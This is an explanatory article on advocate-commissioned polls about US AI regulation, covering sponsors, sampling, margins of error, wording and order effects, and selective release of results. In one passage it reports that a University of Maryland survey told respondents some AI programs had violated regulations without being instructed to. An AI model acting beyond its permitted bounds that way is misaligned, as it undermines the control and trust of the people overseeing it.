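# Polls Commissioned by Advocates in the AI Policy Debate: Sponsor Effects, Political Use and Credibility

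## What commissioned polls are and who pays for polls on AI

In a November 2025 poll, three in four American voters wanted a single national AI policy, according to TechNet's press release *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy*. In a December 2025 poll, voters favored letting states pass their own AI rules by two to one, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release *Majority of Americans Question Trump’s Cozy Relationship with Big Tech* (2026).

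Both are commissioned polls. In each case, an organization with a stake in the answer paid an outside firm, Morning Consult, to conduct the poll. Such polls are now a regular part of the argument over AI law in the United States. Groups that fear a catastrophe from advanced AI pay for them, as do children's advocates, trade associations and AI companies. Unlike an election poll, a poll on AI rules can't be checked against an election result, so readers have to judge it by who paid for it and how it was made.

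### From sponsor to press release

The sponsor is the organization that pays for the poll. It picks the subject, hires the polling firm and has a say in the questionnaire, though outsiders can rarely tell how much. The firm finds respondents, collects and adjusts their answers, and returns a topline, the document that lists each question as asked with the overall percentages. The sponsor then writes the press release.

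Poll reports sometimes identify both the sponsor and the firm that conducted the survey. TechNet (2025) stated that it sponsored a June survey of 2,065 registered voters and that Morning Consult conducted it. By contrast, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey*, a summary of a May 2024 poll on an AI safety proposal, includes a paragraph about the firm but does not name a client.

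The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants stronger regulation, runs its own polls without an outside polling firm. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it wrote the questionnaire and reached 1,007 likely voters through Cint Exchange, a supplier of online survey-takers. This is not strictly a commissioned poll, but it deserves the same scrutiny because AIPI has the same interest in the results as a sponsor would. In 2023, AIPI paid the polling firm YouGov to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and it reports that the results matched closely. That is decent evidence about the quality of AIPI's samples, but not about the quality of its questions, because YouGov asked the same ones.

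Pollsters find respondents in two main ways. Some use opt-in online panels, made up of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Others use a random sample, also called a probability sample, in which the pollster selects people at random. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, draws households at random from a list covering about 97% of households, then recruits people by mail, telephone and home visits. Random sampling costs much more than using an opt-in panel.

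Opt-in polls are vulnerable to fraud. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who heads the center's work on survey methods, estimates that someone running five AI bots through opt-in surveys could make $30,000 a month, compared with about $22 for someone cheating on Pew's own panel. Bogus respondents also tend to answer "yes" and "approve," which matters because advocates on every side like to ask whether people support something. Still, Kennedy says opt-in and random samples can give similar results when measuring what all adults think. Errors are larger among young adults and for rare behaviors or beliefs. AIPI's overall figures are therefore more reliable than its finding that only 50% of voters under 35 prefer required federal review of powerful models to voluntary review.

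The firm then weights the responses. If women are 52% of voters but only 40% of respondents, it counts each woman's answers 1.3 times and each man's 0.8 times. AIPI weighted on gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote; Morning Consult's list for TechNet also included marital status and home ownership. Weighting can only correct imbalances in the characteristics on the list. If an online panel attracts people who are unusually comfortable with technology but typical in age, education and vote, weighting leaves their enthusiasm (or alarm) in the result.

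The public usually sees a poll's press release, which can omit results that appear in the topline. In the Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 60% agreed that AI will enable scientific breakthroughs. The group's release left that out but listed the 69% who expect fewer job opportunities. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 48% named the United States as the leader in AI and 25% named China, but TechNet's release listed only the nearly 70% who worry that other countries are moving faster. Both sponsors also published the full document.

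### What the margin of error covers

Pollsters calculate the basic margin of error as 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of respondents and p is the share giving a particular answer. They report the margin for p = 0.5, where it is largest, which is about 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, meaning that if a firm drew 100 random samples in the same way, the range around each result would contain the population's figure in about 95 of them.

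This arithmetic depends on random selection. According to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, the margin does not apply to opt-in surveys. Opt-in pollsters can still print a plus-or-minus figure, but they have to derive it from a statistical model, and its accuracy depends on the model's assumptions.

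Even the published margins of error are not comparable, because weighting makes a sample less precise and some pollsters allow for this while others apparently do not. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), from a poll of 1,264 voters, has a margin of ±3.7 points that includes the allowance; the standard formula without it would give ±2.8. AIPI's ±4.2 is also well above the formula's ±3.1. The Morning Consult polls for TechNet and for the Tech Oversight Project both have margins of ±2, and the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), with 2,000 respondents, has ±2.2, which are roughly what the formula gives with no allowance for weighting. AIPI's poll looks less precise than TechNet's partly because it has half the respondents and partly because its margin is more realistic.

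A bigger problem is that the margin of error measures only the chance variation in who gets sampled, and leaves out errors caused by people missing from the list, certain people refusing to answer, or the question itself. Kennedy's *Building Trust Through More Realistic Expectations* (2024) cites a review of 2020 election polls in which 55% missed by more than their stated margin. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compares 10,443 American election polls with the certified results and concludes that a stated ±3 is closer to ±6 in practice.

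Doubling the margin of error is sensible for election polls but not enough for issue polls, because question wording can shift answers by much more. In AIPI's own survey, which had a margin of ±4.2 points, 57% would ban local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, but only 38% would when the alternative came with safeguards. The ban was worded the same way in both cases, yet support for it differed by 19 points.

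### Opinion measures, message tests and push polls

A message test presents people with arguments to learn which ones persuade them, whereas surveys meant to record existing opinion give respondents as little information as possible beforehand. Campaigns routinely run message tests, and AAPOR (2022) considers them legitimate research, even when the language is harsh, as long as the statements are not false or misleading.

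A push poll in the strict sense is telephone campaigning disguised as research. Callers may ring many thousands of people, ask one or a few questions all slanted the same way, and hide who they are. According to AAPOR, a real message test usually involves 400 to 1,500 interviews with a random sample, asks about more than one side, and collects details such as age and education. The two can be confused because legitimate firms also often hide the client's name from respondents, since knowing it could bias the answers.

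Journalists use "push poll" more loosely, for any poll with a slanted question. *Tech Industry Uses Push Poll to Stop California AI Bill* (Lovely, 2024) applied it to an industry survey on SB 1047, the California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of large AI models. Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017) argues that a loaded question put to a small sample is a "push question," and that a survey can contain several without being a push poll. The narrower usage is better because it reserves "push poll" for accusations of fraud. But a survey that isn't a push poll can still be a poor guide to public opinion.

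Polls on AI often mix the two legitimate kinds of poll. TechNet reported in June 2025 that 76% preferred a single national policy "after learning about AI development laws," so the figure describes people who had just gone through TechNet's questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, had its respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" before judging it. The description included promised benefits, warnings, and a statement that many researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Hardly anyone has a settled view of superhuman AI, so some explanation is unavoidable, but the results reflect the opinions of people who have read that explanation, and most voters haven't.

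### Interest groups polled long before AI

Advocates were commissioning polls before the AI policy debate. Loomis (2003), in *From Hootie to Harry (and Louise)*, an essay on polling and interest groups published by the Brookings Institution, opens with the example of the Augusta National Golf Club. Facing a campaign to admit women, the club's chairman commissioned a survey that asked respondents to agree or disagree that the campaign's leader cared more about media attention than about women joining. He then announced that most Americans shared the club's view.

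Loomis considered the road builders' February 2003 poll more typical and more effective. The polling firm Zogby asked respondents about 20 questions on highways, security and the economy before asking about a two-cent rise in the gas tax for roads, bridges and mass transit. They backed it by 64% to 34%. Zogby did not ask whether they would rather spend the money on health care.

He observes that the more publicly a group presents its polling, the more likely it is to have manipulated it. When the telephone company Verizon hired pollsters to help it fight a proposed breakup, it wanted accurate data, because bad data would have wrecked its own campaign. A group that commissions a poll for a press release doesn't have that incentive. Polls used in private meetings with legislators fall between the two. A lobbyist may show a legislator figures from the legislator's own district, or results on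 whether a vote for the policy would make people more or less likely to support the senator. The main exceptions to the pattern are surveys that pair a Republican pollster with a Democratic one.

### The sponsors and what they want

Sponsors of AI polls have mostly been open about their purposes, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) more than most. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, from September 2024, described the institute's mission as channeling public feeling about AI to "pressure lawmakers to take action." AIPI planned to use polling to establish itself as an expert and so build relationships with lawmakers. It also wanted to "gauge and shape" public opinion, two aims that are in tension. Its website now describes it as an independent research organization, and its founder, Daniel Colson, separately runs a lobbying group, the AI Policy Network.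 But its appeal to donors still offers polling that "demonstrates voter preferences to elected officials" as a way to align political incentives. AIPI plans to spend $3.87 million in 2026, about a quarter of it on polling, research and events. Over the previous year, it received roughly $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a backer of AI safety work.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superhuman AI under present conditions. The institute reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64% of adults wanted superhuman AI held back until proven safe or never built, and it called the findings a clear mandate for policymakers. When the institute launched a call to prohibit superintelligence, Hardin (2026) put a poll in the headline of *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists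 Call for a Prohibition*.

Two other groups had a direct interest in SB 1047 as its sponsors, which in California means outside groups that back a bill and help to promote it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic AI risk, sponsored the bill, according to a California Senate press release, as did Economic Security Project Action. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from Economic Security Project Action, announced the result while the bill was awaiting the governor's decision. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's big business lobby, opposed the bill and also polled on it.

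Family and children's groups took up polling mainly because of preemption, federal law that would stop states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. Common Sense Media, which rates films and apps for parents and lobbies on children's online safety, published *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) as the Senate weighed a ten-year block on state laws, and used the release to argue for removing the block. For a broader survey of parents and children, Common Sense Media (2026) hired the Republican firm Echelon Insights and the Democratic firm Lake Research Partners, the pairing Loomis praised.

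The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank in Virginia, had run five AI surveys by January 2026, three of them on preemption. Its *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations* (2025) found that 57% opposed preemption and 19% favored it. Congress was then considering adding preemption to a defense bill. The institute also asks the kind of political question Loomis described. Its *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* warns Republicans that pushing rapid AI development will cost them votes, and includes a message test that compared statements by Pope Leo XIV and Senator Josh Hawley with one by the investor Marc Andreessen.

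Axios' *Most Americans are skeptical of Trump's Big Tech ties* (2026) describes the Tech Oversight Project as a nonprofit advocacy group. The group's *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports its polling in the home districts of two members of Congress behind a preemption bill.

The label "industry poll" is not much of a guide to which answer the sponsor hoped for, because industry sponsors have different aims. TechNet, which describes itself as a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives, argues in its release for one national policy in place of many state laws. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* describes this as the AI industry's general position, but not every company shares it. Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, paid for the MassINC poll in Massachusetts,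 where 75% of voters supported a proposed state law on AI safety, according to GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations* (2026). The results came out on July 20, 2026, three days before the scheduled floor debate. Anthropic (2026) also runs its own survey series, with nearly 52,000 Americans in the first wave, whose stated purpose is to understand how the public feels about AI. The Little Tech Association, which speaks for small technology companies against the large ones, sponsored the poll in Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026).

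The polling firm's name does not identify who commissioned a poll. YouGov conducted interviews for the Little Tech Association, the Institute for Family Studies and Economic Security Project Action.

### The independent pollsters

The main organizations that poll on AI without campaigning for a particular AI law are Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC, the Pew Research Center, Gallup and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania. Their questions tend to be broader than the advocates'. Pew's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), for instance, reports that 43% of adults think it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. This finding is relevant to the arguments for a single national policy but doesn't settle them. Annenberg repeatedly asks its core AI questions of a random-sample panel and has run two waves so far in 2026.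 In the first, 65% said that government had done too little to regulate AI.

Independent polls have funders too. The Associated Press and NORC fund their joint polls, and Gallup produced its AI research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit devoted to American competitiveness in technology. Random sampling does not guarantee accuracy. Kennedy points to recent election polls with random samples that were far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly.

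## How wording, answer options and question order change the result

Support for the same data-center ban moved by 19 points when the AI Policy Institute changed only the alternative offered. Gaps of that size are common in survey research, and decades of experiments show what causes them. The experiments also limit what anyone can fairly claim about a poll's slant.

### What a split ballot can measure

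Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, writes a survey answer as a sum:

y = θ + β + ε

Here θ is the respondent's true preference, β is the question bias caused by the wording, and ε is error, such as a misread word or a slip of the finger. Kaufman assumes β is the same for everyone asked the question.

When the answers of a large random sample are averaged, the individual errors mostly cancel because some push up and others push down. The sample's average preference is therefore close to the population's, θ. The bias, β, pushes everyone the same way, so it remains in the average and the published result is roughly θ + β.

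Suppose a poll finds 60% support for an AI bill. True support could be 60% with no bias, 45% with a bias of +15 points, or 70% with a bias of −10 points. Interviewing a million people wouldn't show which is right, because the poll gives only one number and there are two unknowns, true support and bias.

A split ballot gets around part of the problem. The pollster writes two wordings, A and B, and a computer randomly gives each respondent one of them. Random assignment makes the two halves alike in what they want, apart from chance, so θ is the same in both:

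result A = θ + β(A)
result B = θ + β(B)
result A − result B = β(A) − β(B)

Comparing two wordings of a question shows how far apart their results are, but not the true level of support. If 60% support a bill under wording A and 40% under wording B, the wording is responsible for the 20-point difference, but the pollster still doesn't know which wording is fair. A could be inflating support by 20 points, B could be depressing it by 20, or each could be off by 10. A question that describes a bill accurately is better than one that invents provisions, so Kaufman's view that no wording is fair, because politics has no neutral position to measure from, is too strong for practical purposes. Still, calling a wording biased always means comparing it with some other wording.

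Pollsters can isolate the effect of wording by randomly splitting one sample and giving each half a different version of the question. Comparing polls from two sponsors doesn't isolate it, because the samples, dates and surrounding questions also differ. Asking the same person both versions doesn't work either, since the first answer affects the second. Splitting the sample does make the estimates less precise. With 1,000 respondents, each half has 500, and the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so the pollster can easily miss a small wording effect.

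### Arguments before the question

To show how much wording can change a result, Kaufman cites a 2004 chapter by the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*. They asked whether a hate group should be able to hold a political rally. Support was 85% when the question began "Given the importance of free speech" and 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence."

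Most people already care about both free speech and safety. The openings affected which one respondents thought of first, without giving them any new facts. When Sniderman and Theriault gave people both arguments, the answers followed respondents' own general principles more closely. So the 40-point gap shows how much a one-sided argument can change answers when respondents don't also hear the other side.

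The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, put warnings about fines and lost jobs before its question on SB 1047. Advocates of regulation can do the same with warnings about AI. The Program for Public Consultation (2025), at the University of Maryland, told respondents that some AI programs had violated regulations without being instructed to and had unintentionally treated some groups in a biased way. The program's surveys typically then present arguments for and against each proposal. This is fairer than a one-sided opening, but the results still show what people think after a briefing.

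### Agree or disagree

Some people will agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because they want to finish the survey. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser measured it in split-ballot experiments in the 1970s, which they reported in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). About 60% of one random group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime and lawlessness, and about 57% of another group agreed with the opposite statement. When a further group had to choose between the two, 46% blamed individuals and 54% blamed social conditions.

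The Tech Oversight Project used this format, asking voters to agree or disagree with statements that began "I believe artificial intelligence (AI) will...". Majorities agreed with statements about lost jobs, scientific breakthroughs and young people's exposure to harmful content (63%). A person can consistently believe all of these, but acquiescence probably inflated agreement with all of them, including the positive ones.

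Academic researchers also ask people whether they agree with a single statement. Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 82% of Americans in 2018 agreed that AI and robots require careful management. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, measured support by asking how much people agreed that AI "requires regulation." Few people would oppose careful management, so a figure like 82% is weak evidence that people would accept the drawbacks of a particular law. Asking them to choose between two fairly stated positions would be more informative.

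### Missing "don't know" options and loaded labels

A forced choice leaves people with no opinion to pick a side or skip the question. Schuman and Presser found that an explicit "no opinion" option typically drew about a fifth of respondents or more, while the balance among everyone else often barely changed. Leaving the option out can still raise the headline figure for support. If 50% support a bill, 20% oppose it and 30% aren't sure, a poll without "not sure" that keeps the same balance lets the sponsor announce 71% support.

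For comparison, Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers "Not sure" to both web and telephone respondents in its questions on AI's impact and the pace of its development. It also reverses the order of the other answers for some respondents, so that neither end of the scale always comes first.

The labels on the answers also matter. *Accidentally Leading Respondents*, an essay by a pollster, discusses a survey of people who voted for Biden in 2020 but didn't vote for Harris in 2024. Asked which issue mattered most to their vote, 29% chose "Ending Israel's violence in Gaza" and 24% chose "The economy." The other options also had neutral labels, such as "Healthcare," so the Gaza option stood out. The essay compares taking a poll to taking a pop quiz, in which respondents look for clues to the "correct" answer. Nobody can say how many points the label added without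 a second wording to compare it with.

The essay advises advocates who insist on using their usual language to treat the result as an upper bound on support. That advice would apply equally to a safety group asking about "unchecked superintelligence" and a trade association asking about a "patchwork" of state laws.

### Two claims in one item

When a question joins two claims, a single answer doesn't show which claim the respondent had in mind. Schuman and Presser asked whether the United States should send troops if a situation like Vietnam developed elsewhere. Adding the words "to stop a communist takeover" raised support by about 15 points. Some of those extra supporters may have been expressing opposition to communism more than support for sending troops.

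*AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a March 2026 slide deck from the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, includes a question that combined two very different policies in one answer option. Fifty-five percent chose that option, which said tech companies shouldn't make unlimited profits from AI and should be financially responsible for the American jobs it eliminates. The other option said companies should profit as much as the free market allows. A voter who wanted liability for lost jobs but no limit on profits had to choose between them or answer "not sure."

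### Earlier questions

Earlier questions can change the answers to later ones even when each question is fair by itself. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes a Cold War split ballot on whether the United States should admit communist reporters. When this question came first, 37% said yes. When it followed a question about whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most respondents favored, 73% said yes. Many who had claimed the right for their own side felt they had to grant it to the other. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and got 55% and 75%. The effect shrank mainly because more people were willing to admit communist reporters without first being asked about American ones.

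Sponsors of AI polls can also influence answers through question order. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress began its survey of 2,257 likely voters, reported in *National AI Toplines* (2025), by asking whether they trusted technology companies to "adequately prioritize safety." Seventy percent said they distrusted them. The survey asked about regulating AI afterward. TechNet likewise asked a series of questions about AI laws before the one in which 76% supported a single national policy. Neither sponsor published a comparison with a random group that skipped the earlier questions, so the size of the effect is unknown.

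Political questions can also affect the answers to questions that follow them. *Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019), a review of research on factual questions, notes that the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers may be larger right after they have said how they will vote.

Pew randomized the order of its questions about confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI and confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. That stops a fixed order from favoring one side, but each respondent still answers the second question in light of the first. Zaller and Feldman call this kind of remedy a patch, because it hides the effect without explaining it. Fox News warns readers of its AI poll that wording and order can influence results but doesn't say by how much.

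### Why AI bills are especially open to these effects

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on political questions and pick an answer almost at random, to be polite to the interviewer. Such answers became known as nonattitudes. Zaller and Feldman report similar evidence from 1980, when interviewers asked the same people the same questions about relations with Russia and government services twice, six months apart. Only about half gave the same answer both times, and around 30% would have done so by chance.

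Zaller and Feldman explain this instability differently. They argue that most people hold considerations that point both ways on an issue, and answer a question from whichever ones come to mind at the time. In their view, the questionnaire itself brings some of these considerations to mind.

If Converse is right, nonattitudes in a sponsored poll are mostly noise, which pushes results toward an even split without helping the sponsor in particular. But if Zaller and Feldman are right, the sponsor can tilt answers in a chosen direction by deciding what respondents think about just beforehand. The experiments on rallies and reporters fit Zaller and Feldman's account much better, since respondents answering at random wouldn't all move the same way.

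Polls about AI bills are prone to wording effects. Blue Rose found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, about one in five respondents answered "don't know" when asked about less familiar organizations that might manage AI. A voter who has never heard of a bill has little to go on except the pollster's summary, so whoever writes the summary has a lot of influence over the answer. Zaller and Feldman cite research finding that wording affects all types of respondents, not only uninformed ones, and even a well-informed respondent may know an obscure bill only from the question.

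Poll respondents may not have the same technology in mind when asked about AI. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from a research firm's newsletter, looks at two 2025 surveys that seemed to contradict each other. Ipsos asked whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans split almost evenly. Pew found far more people concerned about AI than excited. The firm repeated one of the polls with 500 adults, used AI-assisted interviews to ask what they had been thinking of, and concluded that they weren't all judging the same "AI." This is plausible, but the firm didn't randomly assign the two wordings, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording.

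Published split ballots on AI policy questions are hard to find, a serious gap given how much sponsors argue over wording. The closest recent randomized study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people hypothetical policies with randomly varied features and work out which features raise or lower support. That design can show which kinds of AI regulation people prefer, but not how many points a sponsor gains by describing the same bill differently.

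### Scoring a question by its words

Kaufman tried to build a way to estimate a question's slant from its text alone, which would help if split ballots are rare. He collected more than 8 million speeches, statements and press releases from members of Congress between 1994 and 2017. He gave each text its author's position on a left-right scale based on roll-call votes, then scored each word according to who used it. Suppose Democrats use "undocumented" 30 times per 10,000 words and Republicans use it 10 times. A text containing the word then has a 75% chance of being Democratic. If Democrats score −1 and Republicans +1, the word scores 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (+1) = −0.5. A question's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by how often each appears.

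Kaufman tested the method with 11 wordings of questions on guns, medical marijuana and refugees, randomly assigned among 1,000 online respondents. He also asked 12 political scientists and public opinion scholars to rank the wordings from most liberal to most conservative. The computer's ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking from respondents' answers. The experts' correlation was −0.16, slightly worse than guessing, and they disagreed with each other almost completely. They expected the wording that mentioned a humanitarian crisis to produce the most liberal answers about refugees, but it produced the most conservative answers of the four wordings.

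The computer put the three gun questions in the right order, but on marijuana and refugees it swapped the wordings that came second and fourth. It also handles negation badly because it counts words and short phrases. Kaufman recommends using it to weed out bad questions before testing the rest on people.

A measure of whether a question sounds Democratic or Republican would be even less useful for AI polls, because support for AI regulation crosses party lines. The finding that the experts did badly is more useful to readers of these polls. If experts can't reliably tell which way a phrase will push people, a lobbyist's confident reading of a rival's questionnaire also deserves some doubt.

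### Blue Rose Research and its critic

The Blue Rose deck is a good test case because it drew a detailed attack. Blue Rose works for Democrats, and the deck names no outside client. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favors rapid technological development, responded the same month with *Polling as Propaganda*. ITIF's donors have included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Polling as Propaganda* calls the deck a Democratic messaging document that poses as research.

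ITIF's best criticism is that a question about the government's priorities as AI grows assumes a conflict between workers and companies. One option was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, through new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limits tech companies' profits. The other was to give American companies incentives to innovate and outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. Respondents chose the first by 58% to 20%, and 22% were not sure.

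The two options are uneven, although the "even if" clause in each makes them look balanced. The downside of helping workers falls on tech companies, while the downside of helping companies falls on workers, who make up much of the sample. Blue Rose could have mentioned a downside of helping workers that voters would feel, such as higher taxes. The 58% is still evidence that people sympathize with workers who lose their jobs. It doesn't support the slide's broader heading, that voters "already back worker-protections over tech profits," because the question didn't present that choice evenly.

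The deck's questions about job losses have another problem, which ITIF doesn't mention. In a March survey of 6,594 people, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned that this would happen for any reason. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes job losses caused by AI. Mentioning AI seems to have raised the first figure by calling a specific threat to mind, much as Zaller and Feldman would predict.

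Blue Rose's slides don't support ITIF's claim that it primed respondents with language about a rigged economy. The "rigged" statement was one of two options in a December survey, where 64% chose it over the view that things are mostly fair. The AI results come from separate surveys in January and March, and the line about stacking the deck is Blue Rose's own commentary. Earlier questions in the January and March surveys could still have primed people, but the slides don't give the full question order, so neither side can tell from them.

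ITIF also says that Blue Rose "buries" the finding that 44% of Americans are optimistic about AI and 41% pessimistic, while leading with the 69% who think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful. Both findings are on the same slide, along with a second optimism question that ITIF leaves out. The 44% to 41% result came from asking about the "future development" of AI. When asked about its "long-term impact" on "society as a whole," 18% were optimistic and 39% pessimistic. Wording may not explain the whole difference, because the answer options apparently differed too and Blue Rose doesn't describe randomly assigning respondents to the two questions. ITIF calls the first result "actual public sentiment," which is the sort of selective reading it accuses Blue Rose of.

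The deck's last slide, openly labeled as a message test, reports experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026 that measured how much each of more than 1,000 social-media-style videos increased support for Democrats. An example script promises a guaranteed job to anyone who loses one to AI. The video experiments were separate from the polls, so ITIF goes too far in treating the slide as an admission of what the whole survey was for, though Blue Rose does use both in one argument.

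The slide has merit because it doesn't claim to show what voters already think, and anyone can see whom the research is meant to help. An experiment that randomly assigns people to a video and compares their answers with a control group's is also sounder than a loaded question presented as a measure of opinion. In Kaufman's model, the experiment is designed to measure a difference in β and its result is reported as one, while a press release based on a slanted question reports θ + β as if it were θ.

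The script opens with the claim that AI "is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. The slide gives no source for the projection, and ITIF says the figure has no credible basis. AAPOR requires even message tests to be truthful, so Blue Rose needed to show whose projection this was.

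## Selective release and the sponsor effect measured in election polls

A sponsor can also get a flattering result without slanting any question, by running several polls or asking many questions and publishing only the results that help. Elections are the best place to measure this selective release, because campaigns often commission polls and the votes soon show how far off those polls were.

### Choosing what to publish

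The simplest form of selective release is choosing which whole polls to share. A campaign that polls every week will get some good and some bad results through sampling luck alone, and it can give reporters only the good ones. Silver Bulletin's *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, written by the election forecaster Nate Silver during the 2024 campaign, treats this as normal practice. Internal polls are those that campaigns and their allies commission themselves.

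Sponsors can also choose when to poll. In 2015, Bobby Jindal's presidential campaign released a poll that put him at 8% in Iowa, while almost all independent polls had him at about 2%. The campaign had just spent about $700,000 on television there, according to the political analyst Charlie Cook in CJR's *Why political journalists shouldn't report on internal polling* (2015).

A sponsor can choose which results to release from a single poll. Campaigns sometimes ask several times in one survey how people would vote, to see which messages work, and then give reporters the most favorable result. An advocacy group can do the same with a bill by asking the same people whether they support it before and after a list of arguments, then releasing the more favorable figure.

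Sponsors can even choose between versions of the same poll result. Before Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, David Crowley's campaign published a poll in which he trailed Francesca Hong by nearly 20 points. Washington Monthly reported that the pollsters had also given respondents information about the two candidates, which the campaign didn't specify, and asked again. They then raised the share of older voters to match the 2022 electorate, and the result was a tie. The campaign published both figures, so readers could see how much the two steps had changed the result.

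A complete topline lets readers see which questions the press release left out. It usually won't show how different weighting would change the results, and it doesn't reveal polls that the sponsor never published. Outsiders could count those polls only if sponsors registered every poll before interviewing anyone.

### The arithmetic of the best of five

Suppose exactly half of voters support a bill and a sponsor polls 1,000 of them at random. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points.

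Suppose the sponsor runs five such polls with the same honest questionnaire. Sorted from best to worst, the results will on average be about 51.8%, 50.8%, 50%, 49.2% and 48.2%. By publishing only the best result, the sponsor gains about 1.8 points of support. If everyone picks a side, each extra supporter also means one fewer opponent, so the lead grows by twice as much, about 3.7 points.

The general formula is:

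expected gain = c × standard error

Here c is the average value of the largest of k random draws from a standard bell curve, where k is the number of polls. For five polls, c is 1.16.

| Polls run | Gain on support (points) | Gain on the lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 7.9 |

Running 100 polls instead of five costs 20 times as much but only about doubles the gain from releasing the most favorable one. Weighting helps the sponsor a little because it makes results less precise. If it widens the margin of error by a third, as in MassINC's Massachusetts poll, the most favorable of five polls adds about 2.5 points to measured support.

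Readers can't detect any of this from the published poll. Its margin of error is still ±3.1 points, but that figure applies only if the sponsor committed to publishing the poll before seeing the result. The best of five polls overstates support unless all five come out low, which happens one time in 32. It is too high by more than 3.1 points about 12% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single poll.

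Even so, luck can't explain the largest gaps between advocates' polls. If two rival sponsors each published the most favorable of five polls, their results would be about 3.7 points apart on support. To be 30 points apart, each would need a poll that was wrong by 15 points, which is more than nine standard errors, and would have to run roughly a billion trillion polls to expect one.

Sampling error doesn't limit how much a sponsor can gain by choosing between questions, because a larger sample doesn't shrink a wording effect. The AI Policy Institute published both of its data-center results, which were 19 points apart. A sponsor that published only the result it preferred would have gained about ten times as much as it could by publishing the most favorable of five polls.

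### Partisan polls checked against other polls and results

The political scientist Charles Franklin studied published polls from the 2000 and 2002 elections. According to National Journal's *What Makes A Poll Partisan?*, the polls that the political newsletter The Hotline classified as partisan favored the sponsor's candidate by about 2.9 points and underrated the opponent by about as much, shifting the lead by nearly 6 points toward the sponsor's side.

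Selective release could produce an effect of that size by itself. A campaign would need to publish the best of about 20 polls with 1,000 respondents each, or the best of five with 400 each. HuffPost's 2010 article *Dueling Partisan Polls Confirm A Toss-Up In Illinois Senate Race* also describes selective release as probably a large factor. In polls taken within a few days of each other, Republican Mark Kirk's campaign had him ahead by nine points, while the Democratic Governors Association had his opponent, Alexi Giannoulias, ahead by three. Seventeen public polls since June had ranged from a four-point lead for Kirk to a two-point lead for Giannoulias.

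Selective release can't explain the whole effect, though. After the 2012 election, a New Republic reporter got access to Mitt Romney's internal polls. Nobody had picked these out for the press, yet they leaned toward Romney by almost 5 points on average. Public polls also leaned his way, but by less. Republican pollsters later admitted that they had wrongly expected turnout among minority and younger voters to fall from its 2008 level, according to CJR.

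Silver offers several reasons why a campaign might fool itself. Its staff tend to be believers, and their bosses don't enjoy bad news. A campaign also needs accurate polls less than one might think. To decide whether to advertise in Wisconsin or North Carolina, it needs to know where the race is closer, and polls that lean 5 points its way in every state will still show that. This weakens Loomis's argument that groups polling for their own use want accurate data. They want data accurate enough for the decision at hand, which a consistent lean often doesn't affect.

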